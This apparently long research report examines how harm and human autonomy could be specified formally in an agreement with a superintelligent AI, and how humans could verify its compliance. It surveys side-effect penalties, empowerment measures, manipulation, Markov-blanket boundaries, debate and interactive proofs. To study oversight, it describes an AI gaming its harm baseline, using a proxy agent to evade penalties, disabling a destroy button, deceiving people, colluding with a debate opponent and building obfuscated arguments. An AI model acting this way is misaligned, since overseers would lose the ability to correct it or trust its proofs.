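If harm is measured against the world as it was at signing, the AI is answerable for everything that changes afterwards. If people took up motorcycling and more of them died, the AI could keep its promise only by stopping them from riding. Comparing the world with one in which the AI never acted avoids this problem, but protects people less as they come to depend on the AI. A baseline in which the AI does nothing from today is worse, because the AI could first make itself indispensable and then compare its conduct with stopping altogether, which would kill 15,000 people. Holding the AI to last year's conduct protects people who depend on it, but makes any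 help it gives a permanent duty, so it has a reason to give none. If the AI had to do the best it can, it would have to work for humans full time, and they could not tell what its best was.

The AI also has to be prevented from choosing the baseline against which harm is measured. Beckers and colleagues criticise the default-action definition using the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison here is with no treatment. They note that any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. An AI that could name its own standard procedure as the baseline could therefore give a valid proof that anything in the procedure does zero harm.

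### Measures of side effects

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop robots from breaking things that their instructions didn't mention. They hoped to penalise large changes to the world without having to say which changes were harmful. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for closing off possibilities. If R(x → s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, b is the baseline state and c is the current one, the penalty is the average over all states s of

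max{0, R(b → s) − R(c → s)}.

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the agent receives a penalty. Moving the vase brings almost no penalty, because the agent can move it back.

The paper names three bad incentives that a poor design can create. An agent with the "interference" incentive stops other people's changes to the world. An agent with the "offsetting" incentive undoes its own good work to get back to the baseline. For example, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. With "magnitude insensitivity", an agent receives no further penalty for irreversible actions after the first.

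To avoid offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. But an agent driving a car will crash if it does nothing, so the penalty ignores a crash that the agent causes in some other way. The baseline could instead be "follow the road", but they note that such a baseline is hard to define for all tasks at once.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation soon afterwards. The designer picks a set of goals, which may be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. The penalty for action a in state s is the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| over the goals, where Qᵢ is the agent's expected success at goal i. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a video game based on patterns of living cells. With a single randomly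 generated goal, the agent still did its task and avoided many side effects. Krakovna and colleagues tried a related idea in the same year, rewarding agents for staying able to do possible future tasks.

The human side could check such penalties in a small simulated world, but they have serious defects as treaty terms. They apply to the agent's own options, so, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out, an agent might get around them by building a second agent to act for it. They also treat all changes alike. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states people value more, but drafters who set those weights are still choosing a measure of welfare. A 2021 review by David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans still listed the baseline among the main design choices that cause problems.

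### An argument that no one can specify harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that every formal specification of harm must leave something out, however good the drafting. Let O be the true verdict on a case, "harmful" or "not harmful", and let I be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is beforehand. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; I) < H(O) whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification. The proof has two premises:

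1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would have I(O; I) = H(O), which means that it fully determined O.

The second premise is a standard fact of information theory, but the first assumes what the theorem is meant to prove. The result of a coin toss in the next room is external to a notebook, but if a reliable witness writes it down there, the notebook contains the whole bit. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) adds the condition that H(O) is above zero and derives the result from the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message about something cannot add information about it. But that inequality permits the two quantities to be equal, and the coin meets the added condition.

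A narrower conclusion does follow if people disagree. Young imagines a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. If six of ten judges with the same facts call a choice harmful and four don't, any rule contradicts at least four of them. How often people disagree like this is an empirical question, and Young suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm. Young proposes measuring H(O) by how much people disagree, but H(O) can be high even when no one disagrees. If a quarter of all cases are harmful and every judge agrees on which, H(O) is about 0.81 bits.

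An incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values indicating more dangerous systems. Suppose a quarter of cases are harmful. A rule that forbids half of all cases, including every harmful one, scores 0.38. A rule that forbids only harmful cases but misses one in twenty of them scores 0.89, even though it permits some harm and the first rule permits none. In an agreement with a superintelligence, forbidding too much is better than forbidding too little, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between these errors.

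Young also recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that, like a circuit breaker, work regardless of what its software does. Clause 7 could forbid the AI's machines from pressing on a person with more than 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram bag, without that person's logged consent. This rule needs no baseline, but it covers only one kind of harm.

### Clause 7 in full

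For everything else, the parties can adapt the default-action formula.

- Model: M is a published program that takes a plan and a list e of background factors, and returns the state of every person on a register.
- Welfare: Uₚ is a number from 0 to 1, which a published table assigns to person p's state.
- Baseline: β is a plan written by humans, under which the AI continues its existing services for five years after giving notice and does nothing else.
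- Harm: hₚ(π) = Σ P(e) × max{0, Uₚ(M(β, e)) − Uₚ(M(π, e))}, summed over all e.
- Condition: for the AI's whole plan π for each year, hₚ(π) ≤ 10⁻⁶ for every p, and the sum of hₚ(π) over all p is at most 10.

Without the second limit, the AI could expose all eight billion people to the most harm the first limit allows, which would equal 8,000 deaths a year. The condition covers the whole year's plan because the AI could otherwise split a dangerous project into a thousand small ones, each of which could meet the condition. A notice period prevents the AI from halving its hospital service overnight, but doesn't require it to provide the service forever.

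The harm formula runs two copies of the model side by side with the same background factors, much as self-composition does for clause 5. With 100 yes-or-no factors, it has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The summing protocol handled a sum of that size in 100 rounds, and it could be applied here once someone has turned the model into arithmetic. The causal definition is harder to evaluate. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, though the problem is still in PSPACE for finite models. A superintelligence could prove either kind of statement, but the proof would show only that plan π stays within the limits in model M, by welfare table U, compared with baseline β. If the model leaves out a disease that the plan would spread, the proof would still be valid even though the plan would kill people.

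The model therefore needs the agreement of scientists who did not get it from the AI and who have tested its predictions against events. Both parties need to agree on the baseline, because it determines what the AI owes. Governments could negotiate the limits on risk, as they do for medicines and air travel. The welfare table is harder to delegate. A table that ranks survival above everything else would count a forced blood transfusion as a benefit to a Jehovah's Witness, who may regard it as a grave wrong. People born after signing would have had no say in these terms. They could ask to reopen them, but by then the AI might be strong enough to refuse.

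## The promise to respect human autonomy

Clause 8 of the specimen agreement, in which the AI promises to respect human autonomy, would cover the wrong in a forced blood transfusion better than a ban on harm does. But "autonomy" can mean at least three things. It can mean having options, which a prisoner mostly lacks. It can mean deciding for one's own reasons, which a man under hypnosis does not do even if every option is open to him. Or it can mean not being under someone else's rule. The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates this last meaning with a slave whose master is kind. The slave does as he likes, but only while the master allows it.

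An AI could give people many more options while shaping what they want. It could also leave their minds alone but keep the power to take away all their options. Researchers have developed formal measures mainly for the options people have.

### Counting reachable futures

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is an engineer's term for the most information that a line can carry. Here the line runs from a person's actions A to a later state S of the world:

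empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the entropy of the later state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all probability distributions she could use to choose her actions. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach.

Suppose a woman lives at a junction with roads to a hospital, a school, a market and a polling station. Her four possible destinations give her 2 bits of empowerment. If an AI closes any two of the roads, she has 1 bit left. If it adds roads to four different empty fields, she has eight destinations and 3 bits, although she doesn't want to visit any of the fields. The AI could close the roads to the hospital and the polling station, build roads to ten different empty fields, and raise her empowerment to 3.6 bits. A rule that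 the AI must never lower anyone's empowerment would permit this.

Redundant actions, at least, do not increase the measure. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), by Jung, Polani and Stone, considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, it transmits only about 0.08 bits, but its empowerment is 1 bit because it can bring about two different results.

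Drafters could also define the measure to ignore the fields. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that an agent need not care about the whole future state, so the modeller picks a "sensor" that selects the parts that count. Whoever picks the sensor therefore decides what matters to her. With a sensor that registers every field as "elsewhere", the eight roads lead to five outcomes, or 2.3 bits.

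### Power to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals in place of outcomes. Let V(g) be the probability that a person would reach goal g if she were pursuing it, given a model of how people behave. Her power is

log₂ of the sum of V(g)² over all the goals on a list.

Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same as her empowerment. The two measures can differ when results are uncertain, because the new one squares each probability. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results. Her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if she could choose between two certain results. Her power on the new measure is 0 bits, because each of the four results has probability one half, the squares of these probabilities add up to 1, and log₂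 1 is 0.

The model of behaviour can also include human error. Suppose a person faces k options and picks the one she wants with probability 20/(k + 19). With 19 options she succeeds about half the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options she succeeds about one time in six and has 1.5 bits of power, although her empowerment rises to 6.6 bits. An AI that maximised her power would therefore offer her about 19 options.

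Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a human from the goal. The robot did not know the goal, and its only objective was to increase the human's power. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge. In one example, a person has three moves and four possible goals. Under one robot policy, she can flip any one of seven switches at each move, or none, but can reach no goal. This allows 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work, but she can reach any goal. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, since she can reach any of four goals at any of three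 moves or reach none. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first policy. Even in random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, the two measures ranked situations only roughly alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

A measure that counts the goals a person can achieve depends on which goals are listed. If the list has four goals and one of them is voting, a person who can no longer vote loses 0.42 bits. If the list also includes 28 brands of soap, she loses 0.05 bits. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the form of the measure from axioms, one of which is that the labels on goals make no difference. They warn that a badly chosen set of goals, or a convenient model of human behaviour, could lead to "wishful thinking".

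An agreement covers many people, so the drafters also need a rule for trade-offs between them. In the 2025 version, each person adds 1/X to a total that the robot tries to keep low, where X is her effective number of options. Heitzig and Potham chose this so that no gain to one other person who already has a choice could make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. Gains to two other people can make up for it. For example, if three people have two options each, the total is 1.5. If one drops to a single option and the other two rise to five each, the total falls to 1.4, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper has a parameter ξ that strengthens the protection. Its formula implies that ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to everyone else alive.

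The problem also arises in practice. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in a small grid shared with a bystander. They compared the bystander's influence on the future with a baseline they chose, in which the assistant acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts. The 96 per cent came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. When they made the assistant value the bystander's influence too, the bystander often gained influence, but the user reached fewer goals.

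### The kind master

If autonomy is measured by the options a person has, a slave whose kind master leaves those options open counts as free. Maximising that measure can even mean keeping the master. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a button that destroys it, both of which the robot can disable. In most cases, a robot that maximises human power leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it.

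A formal version of Pettit's kind of freedom could measure the outcomes a person can reach and take the minimum over everything the AI is still able to do. If a woman can reach eight outcomes with the AI's help, four if it ignores her and one if it turns against her, the usual measure gives 3 bits and the worst-case measure gives 0. Heitzig and Potham already use a minimum of this kind, though for another purpose. In their model, the human plans for the worst action the robot has not ruled out by a binding commitment, which gives the robot a reason to make commitments. A superintelligence could raise the worst-case figure only by giving up abilities, and it would have to prove that it had given them up.

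### The same message, sent twice

Suppose an AI tells a depositor, truthfully, that her bank's reserves fell by a fifth last quarter. In one case, she had asked whether the bank was sound. In the other, the AI wants the bank to fail and has picked her out of a million customers because her records suggest she panics easily. In both cases she can withdraw her money or leave it, with the same results, so her empowerment is 1 bit, and the words in the log are identical.

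The goal-based measure does slightly better. A lie about which form closes an account would lower it, because she would then fail to do what she intended. But the sum runs over all the goals she might have, so a message that only replaces one goal with another leaves it unchanged. Deception can also raise it. Heitzig and Potham note that their robot might give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would make everyone less able to reach their goals. If fishermen keep to a quota only when they think the others do, a robot could falsely tell each of them that the rest are complying, and the stock would recover, giving everyone more options. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for such false beliefs, which would require measuring what people believe.

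Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their accounts need different data.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence. A formal term based on this definition could require every message to carry a label giving its sender and purpose, and a verifier could check that the label is there. The verifier could not tell from the label whether the reader understood how the message influenced her, because that is a fact about her mind. Manipulation can also be open, as when a mother sighs on the phone that her child never visits.

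On another view, associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. Drafters would then need a model of human thought that distinguishes reflection from other mental processes. They could try a counterfactual test of whether the person would have remained unpersuaded if the evidence had pointed the other way. This is a hyperproperty, meaning that it compares several possible courses of events, so checking it requires a reliable simulation of the person or experiments on many similar people.

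Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or feelings that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards, such as a fear he knows to be exaggerated. The depositor's case fits this account well. To apply it to an AI, a verifier would need to read the AI's beliefs, which nobody can yet do reliably. Even then, the verifier would pass an AI that sincerely held bad standards.

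Others treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which brings back the baseline problem. Michael Klenk considers it a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator picks whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person what reasons she has. This account may be the easiest to approximate formally, because it concerns how the AI selects its messages. The AI could prove that the program writing them receives no predictions of what the reader will do. But this condition would rule out good teaching, since good teachers also predict how pupils will react. A program that meets it might also have learned persuasive habits in training, before anyone removed the predictions.

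### How well AI already persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that measured this kind of influence, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

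| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

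Every participant could still choose any rating, so a measure of their options would have stayed the same in all of these conversations. The study does not show that the AI manipulated anyone, and much of what it did was supply facts. But participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Requiring a label might not help much, since earlier work, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

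One restriction did close the gap. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A cap on words and speed can be stated as a formal predicate, like a cap on compute. It would bring a system like those in the study down to the level of a champion debater, though the system could still talk to millions of people at once. The same cap might not hold a superintelligence to that level, because it might need far fewer words.

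The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little personal stake, so the figures may not apply to conversations with a daily companion or a family doctor.

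### Boundaries and Markov blankets

Another approach starts from the boundary between a person and the world. In a series of essays that began in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch divides the world at each moment into a person's inside, the boundary through which the world affects her (such as her eyes and ears), the boundary through which she acts (such as her hands and voice), and the environment, meaning everything else. The two boundaries form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens the inside from the outside. If the blanket is intact, the environment gives no information about her next inner state beyond what the present state of her inside and her boundaries already gives. Critch measures a breach by how much additional information the environment does give.

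Suppose a woman's next decision is either 0 or 1. If she makes it from memory and from what she has just heard, the rest of the world gives no further information about the decision, and the leak is 0 bits. If a hidden implant sets her decision to match a coin toss in the AI's data centre, the leak is 1 bit.

David Dalrymple, who led the paper on guaranteed safe AI, has proposed using such boundaries in safety specifications, so that an AI may cross a person's boundary only with her consent. He conjectured that a modest set of such prohibitions might be enough to prevent most catastrophes, without a full theory of what people value. The condition is attractive for a treaty because it is mathematical and doesn't depend on anyone's welfare. It would cover secret implants and, with the right choice of boundary, drugs in the water supply. It would not cover lies, because a lie enters through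 the ears as any other sentence does, so every conversation in the persuasion study would score 0 bits.

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski objected that the definition assumes the boundary it is meant to identify. If a model divides a house into small cubes of space, no fixed set of cubes is the boundary of a woman at the kitchen table, because she may walk to the door or to the window. A set large enough for both routes would include the furniture and perhaps the AI's robot. The modellers could use different cubes at each moment, but to choose the right ones they would need some other way of finding her.

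Demski later withdrew the objection. In the discussion under *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, one participant said that an agent's boundary basically is a Markov blanket, but agreed that the simplest version has no component specifying where the agent is. A Markov blanket also doesn't show that something is an agent, since, as *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out, a rock has fairly clear boundaries too. In a conversation recorded in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski said he saw no fundamental reason why the right mathematics could not exist. He wanted a definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", which would depend on the AI's aims as well as the flow of information.

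The parties to a treaty could avoid part of the difficulty by keeping a register of people and treating each person's skin as the boundary. But checking the condition would require knowing where eight billion bodies were at every moment, and many people would regard that surveillance as a breach of clause 8.

### What consent adds

Consent makes it acceptable for surgeons to cross people's boundaries. It is easy to formalize as a logged event. The atom "person p signed form f at time t" is true or false, and a proof could show that no operation took place without a signed form. But valid consent must also be informed, voluntary and open to withdrawal, and the AI can influence the first two through the channel that the boundary condition leaves open. A superintelligence could presumably persuade people to sign if it wanted their signatures. In the persuasion study, 48 per cent of participants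 who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

The definition then becomes circular, because the AI may cross a boundary with valid consent, consent is valid only if nobody manipulated the person, and the boundary condition was supposed to help define manipulation. Drafters could break the circle with a crude rule that counts consent only if the person gives it twice, six months apart, without hearing from the AI in between, since the AI's effect on attitudes mostly faded within months. That rule would be unworkable for an urgent operation, and the evidence concerns opinions on policy, where the AI's influence may fade faster than it would on a decision about one's own body.

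Consent also has to come from the right people. A dam that one village wants may flood another, and the bystanders in the simulated grids never agreed to anything. If everyone affected had a veto, the AI could do almost nothing in public, but if a majority could consent for the rest, the minority would again be under someone else's rule.

### A formal version of clause 8

Four rules cover part of the promise.

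- Options: for every person p on a register and every goal g on a list that humans wrote, the probability that p reaches g if she tries is at least a published floor. A published model calculates it on the assumption that the AI does the worst that its hardware and commitments allow.
- Control: "a human authority shuts the AI down" is one of the goals on the list.
- Speech: the AI sends a person at most 55 words every 90 seconds, and the program that writes them receives no prediction of her choices.
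- Body: nothing made or controlled by the AI enters a person's body without her consent, given twice as above, except for emergency treatments on an agreed list.

Setting a separate floor for each goal prevents the trick with the empty fields, because no number of new roads can make up for a lost polling station. A fixed floor also needs no baseline, though it would not rise as people grew richer. The rules on options and control depend on the model and on a complete account of the AI's hardware. Only the word limit in the speech rule can be checked from a log of messages. The other half of that rule requires a proof about the AI's design.

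None of this guarantees that people decide for their own reasons. Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that a desire is truly a person's own if she wants to have it. A reluctant smoker's craving for cigarettes fails this test because she does not want to have it. An interview could record whether a person endorses her desires, but not how she came to endorse them. At the permitted rate, an AI that talked to a child for an hour a day would send her about 16 million words in 20 years. Even if everything it said were true, she might grow up endorsing every desire it had given her.

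## Human judgement inside the proof

The formal versions of clauses 7 and 8 replace "harm" and "autonomy" with models, tables and limits that the parties publish in advance. The parties could instead leave the words undefined and ask people to apply them. The AI would prove every claim whose terms are precisely defined, and the verifier would ask a human judge wherever the proof depended on whether an act was harmful. This helps only if the verifier needs far fewer judgements than a full review would take.

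### The judge as an oracle

Complexity theorists would model the judge as an oracle, which answers a program's questions by a method they leave unspecified. Given a question written as a string u, the oracle returns O(u), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program can query it many times, combine the answers by fixed rules, and make each question depend on earlier answers. If the AI performs a million acts in a year, Clause 7 becomes a very short program that queries the oracle with "was this act harmful?" for each act and reports a breach if any answer is yes.

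Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe the same problem in the training of language models. A model writes a long legal contract, and only people can judge whether each passage is right. Paying someone to read the whole contract for a single training label costs too much. Chen and colleagues want a proof in which the verifier works much faster than the prover and consults the oracle far less often than the full program does.

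### Why the classic theorem does not carry over

The clause 7 program needs hardly any memory, but the proof of Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't carry over to it, because that proof needs a formula for everything the program computes. In the sum-check example, the verifier finished by evaluating a polynomial at the random point (12, 40, 7). Suppose the eight entries are now verdicts on eight acts, of which only the third was harmful. The polynomial that matches these verdicts equals 14 at that point, modulo 101. A judge can't report this number, because (12, 40, 7) doesn't describe any act, and the verifier can calculate it only after collecting all eight verdicts.

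In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it holds whatever the oracle is. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 proof that Shamir's theorem does not relativize. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety.

Clause 7 shows why no better protocol can make the theorem hold. None of the papers on oracles applies its results to treaties, so what follows about clause 7 is this report's own reasoning.

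1. Suppose all million acts were harmless. An honest AI convinces the verifier, who puts 100 questions to the judge, chosen in any way she likes.
2. Her chances of asking about each act add up to at most 100. There must therefore be an act that she asks about with probability at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000.
3. Now suppose that exactly this act was harmful. The AI says whatever the honest AI would have said. Unless the verifier happens to ask about that act, she hears the same messages and the same answers as before, so she accepts.

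She catches the AI once in 10,000 tries, which is no better than picking 100 acts at random. The argument holds whatever the two sides say to each other. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version.

In 2025 Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no kind of interactive proof works for every computation with an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the difficulty comes from programs that ask the oracle many questions and whose result depends on every answer, because the verifier then has to check every call herself. Guan and colleagues add that the obstacle remains even if the proof only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power, so cryptography doesn't remove it. One way around it is to add a second AI that argues against the first. The other is to keep a single prover and accept only some computations.

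### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. To see why an opponent helps, suppose debater A lies about the result of a trillion-step computation. Debater B asks A what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. Whatever A answers, at least one half of the computation must be wrong. B picks a wrong half, A describes the memory at its midpoint, and so on. After 40 rounds, a single false step remains. If it is arithmetic, the judge checks it. If it is a call to the oracle, a person answers that one question. If A had told the truth, every half would have been correct and B would have lost at the last step.

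The result relativizes because a call to the oracle is another kind of step. Irving and colleagues showed that debates of polynomial length can settle every question in PSPACE. They called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach PSPACE.

Some models of debate give the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, while the verifier puts few questions to the judge, ideally a fixed number. It also allows for a judge who answers the same question differently on different days. The honest debater then wins only with high probability, and the parties can repeat the debate and accept the majority result. *Debate is efficient with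 your time* (2026) finds that the number of transcript bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. For an input of a million bits the logarithm is about 20, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor that multiplies it.

A debate over clause 7 can be very short. The AI claims that none of its million acts was harmful, the opponent names act 412,007 as a counterexample, and the verifier asks the judge about that act alone.

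But the opponent has to know which act to name. The limit proved by Li and colleagues applies to the opponent's and the verifier's questions to the judge combined, so an opponent that can learn what people consider harmful only by asking them does no better than random checks. To do better, it needs its own reliable way of predicting human verdicts, which it must apply to a million acts that a superintelligence may have designed to look innocent.

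The opponent also needs a reason to win. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which argues for the truth. The opponent needn't be honest, since a reward for each proven breach might be enough. But a copy of the AI could share the original's goals and keep quiet, or the AI could offer the opponent more to stay silent than the humans offer it to report breaches. An AI that humans had built and understood would be easier to trust, but it would probably be weaker and so easier to fool.

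Victims can sometimes play the opponent's role. If the AI's machines flatten someone's house, the victim can identify the act without help, and courts rely on such complaints. But a person whose cancer comes from a chemical the AI released ten years earlier probably doesn't know there is an act to identify.

### Obfuscated arguments

Naming the act doesn't always settle the dispute. Suppose the opponent names a new treatment for drinking water that it says will shorten lives 20 years from now. A judge can't check this by looking at the treatment, so the AI defends the treatment with 100 sub-claims about chemistry and biology, each of which it can support with 100 more.

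Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A debater can construct a false argument of this kind with fairly little effort, while an equally powerful opponent can't find the flaw. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails. The judge can't count this failure against the debater, because an opponent who faces a sound argument can't name a bad step either. If one sub-claim in 100 is false at each of three levels, an opponent who has to guess reaches a false claim at the bottom on average once in a million tries.

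Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover–estimator debate, a protocol that works for arguments that don't depend too delicately on single steps. According to Li and colleagues, its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and ensures only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may be complicated to find. The protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same arguments without these two weaknesses.

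One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The other, Bob, first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to errors, and if it is, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice breaks it down in the same way. This repeats until the last step, where a human judge checks a single claim.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, the probability that he picks a misdescribed paper is at least 17/66, or about a quarter. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false description could change the result, and Bob's chance of picking that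 paper is 1/50.

Fractional block sensitivity measures this. It is the largest total weight that can be given to the sets of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion, when the sets containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case and 50 in the second. If Bob picks a sub-claim with the best probabilities, his worst-case chance of hitting a false one is 1 divided by this sensitivity.

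With a sensitivity of 4 at each of five levels, one run has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 runs, with one human judgement each, raise the chance to 99 per cent. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, this is far fewer judgements than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. The method also answers Barnes's objection for arguments of this type, because Bob has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't have to know where the flaw is.

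The argument for Clause 7 is not of this type, because the claim "every one of these million acts was harmless" has a sensitivity of one million. If the parties forbid such sensitive arguments, the AI loses the debate even when it has harmed nobody. If they allow them and one act was harmful, Bob's random pick finds it in only about one run in a million. Regrouping the acts doesn't help. The AI could claim that both halves of the record are clean, then both halves of each half, and so on for 20 levels. Each level then has a sensitivity of only 2, but these multiply to 2²⁰, which is about a million.

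Li and colleagues think their restriction is natural, because people should distrust an argument that rests on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. This is persuasive when the judgements are evidence for a general conclusion. In a prohibition, however, each case matters by itself, and one death should make "the AI killed nobody" false.

### One prover and a robust computation

Since Bob only samples, a simple program run by the human side could take his place. Chen and colleagues leave out the opponent altogether. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In outline, the proof has three steps:

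1. The AI writes down every question that the computation asks, with the answer it says a judge would give.
2. It proves that the computation, run with these answers, produces the claimed result. This step needs no judge, so ordinary proof techniques work.
3. The verifier picks entries at random and puts those questions to the judge.

If the claimed result is false and the computation is ε-robust, more than a fraction ε of the AI's answers must be wrong, since fewer errors could not have changed the result. Each random question exposes a wrong answer with probability above ε, so the AI passes k questions with probability below (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 1 per cent, a cheating AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 459 questions. The number of questions needed is of the order of 1/ε, however long the record is.

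The AI must not be able to change the list after it learns which entries the verifier will check, and she can't prevent this by storing a billion entries herself. Chen and colleagues offer two solutions. The AI can first send a checksum, a string much shorter than the list, chosen so that no two lists close to the true one share it. This works even if the AI has unlimited computing power, but the number of questions also grows with the number of stages at which one answer decides the next question. Alternatively, the AI can commit to the list with a cryptographic hash, which keeps the number of questions near 1/ε but assumes that some problem is too hard for the AI. Guan and colleagues mention results found by AI, still under review, that would weaken the widely used elliptic-curve cryptography if correct.

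Guan and colleagues avoid that assumption when the verifier controls the machine on which the AI runs. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI once it has computed the list, asks about one entry, then restores the snapshot and asks about another. The AI can't adapt its second answer to the first question because it no longer remembers that question. In one experiment, they checked computations that make up to 67 million calls to an oracle, and limited a cheating AI's chance of success to one in a trillion. The verifier needed about 76 calls. However, the oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits. So few calls can also give this much certainty only if the computations are extremely robust.

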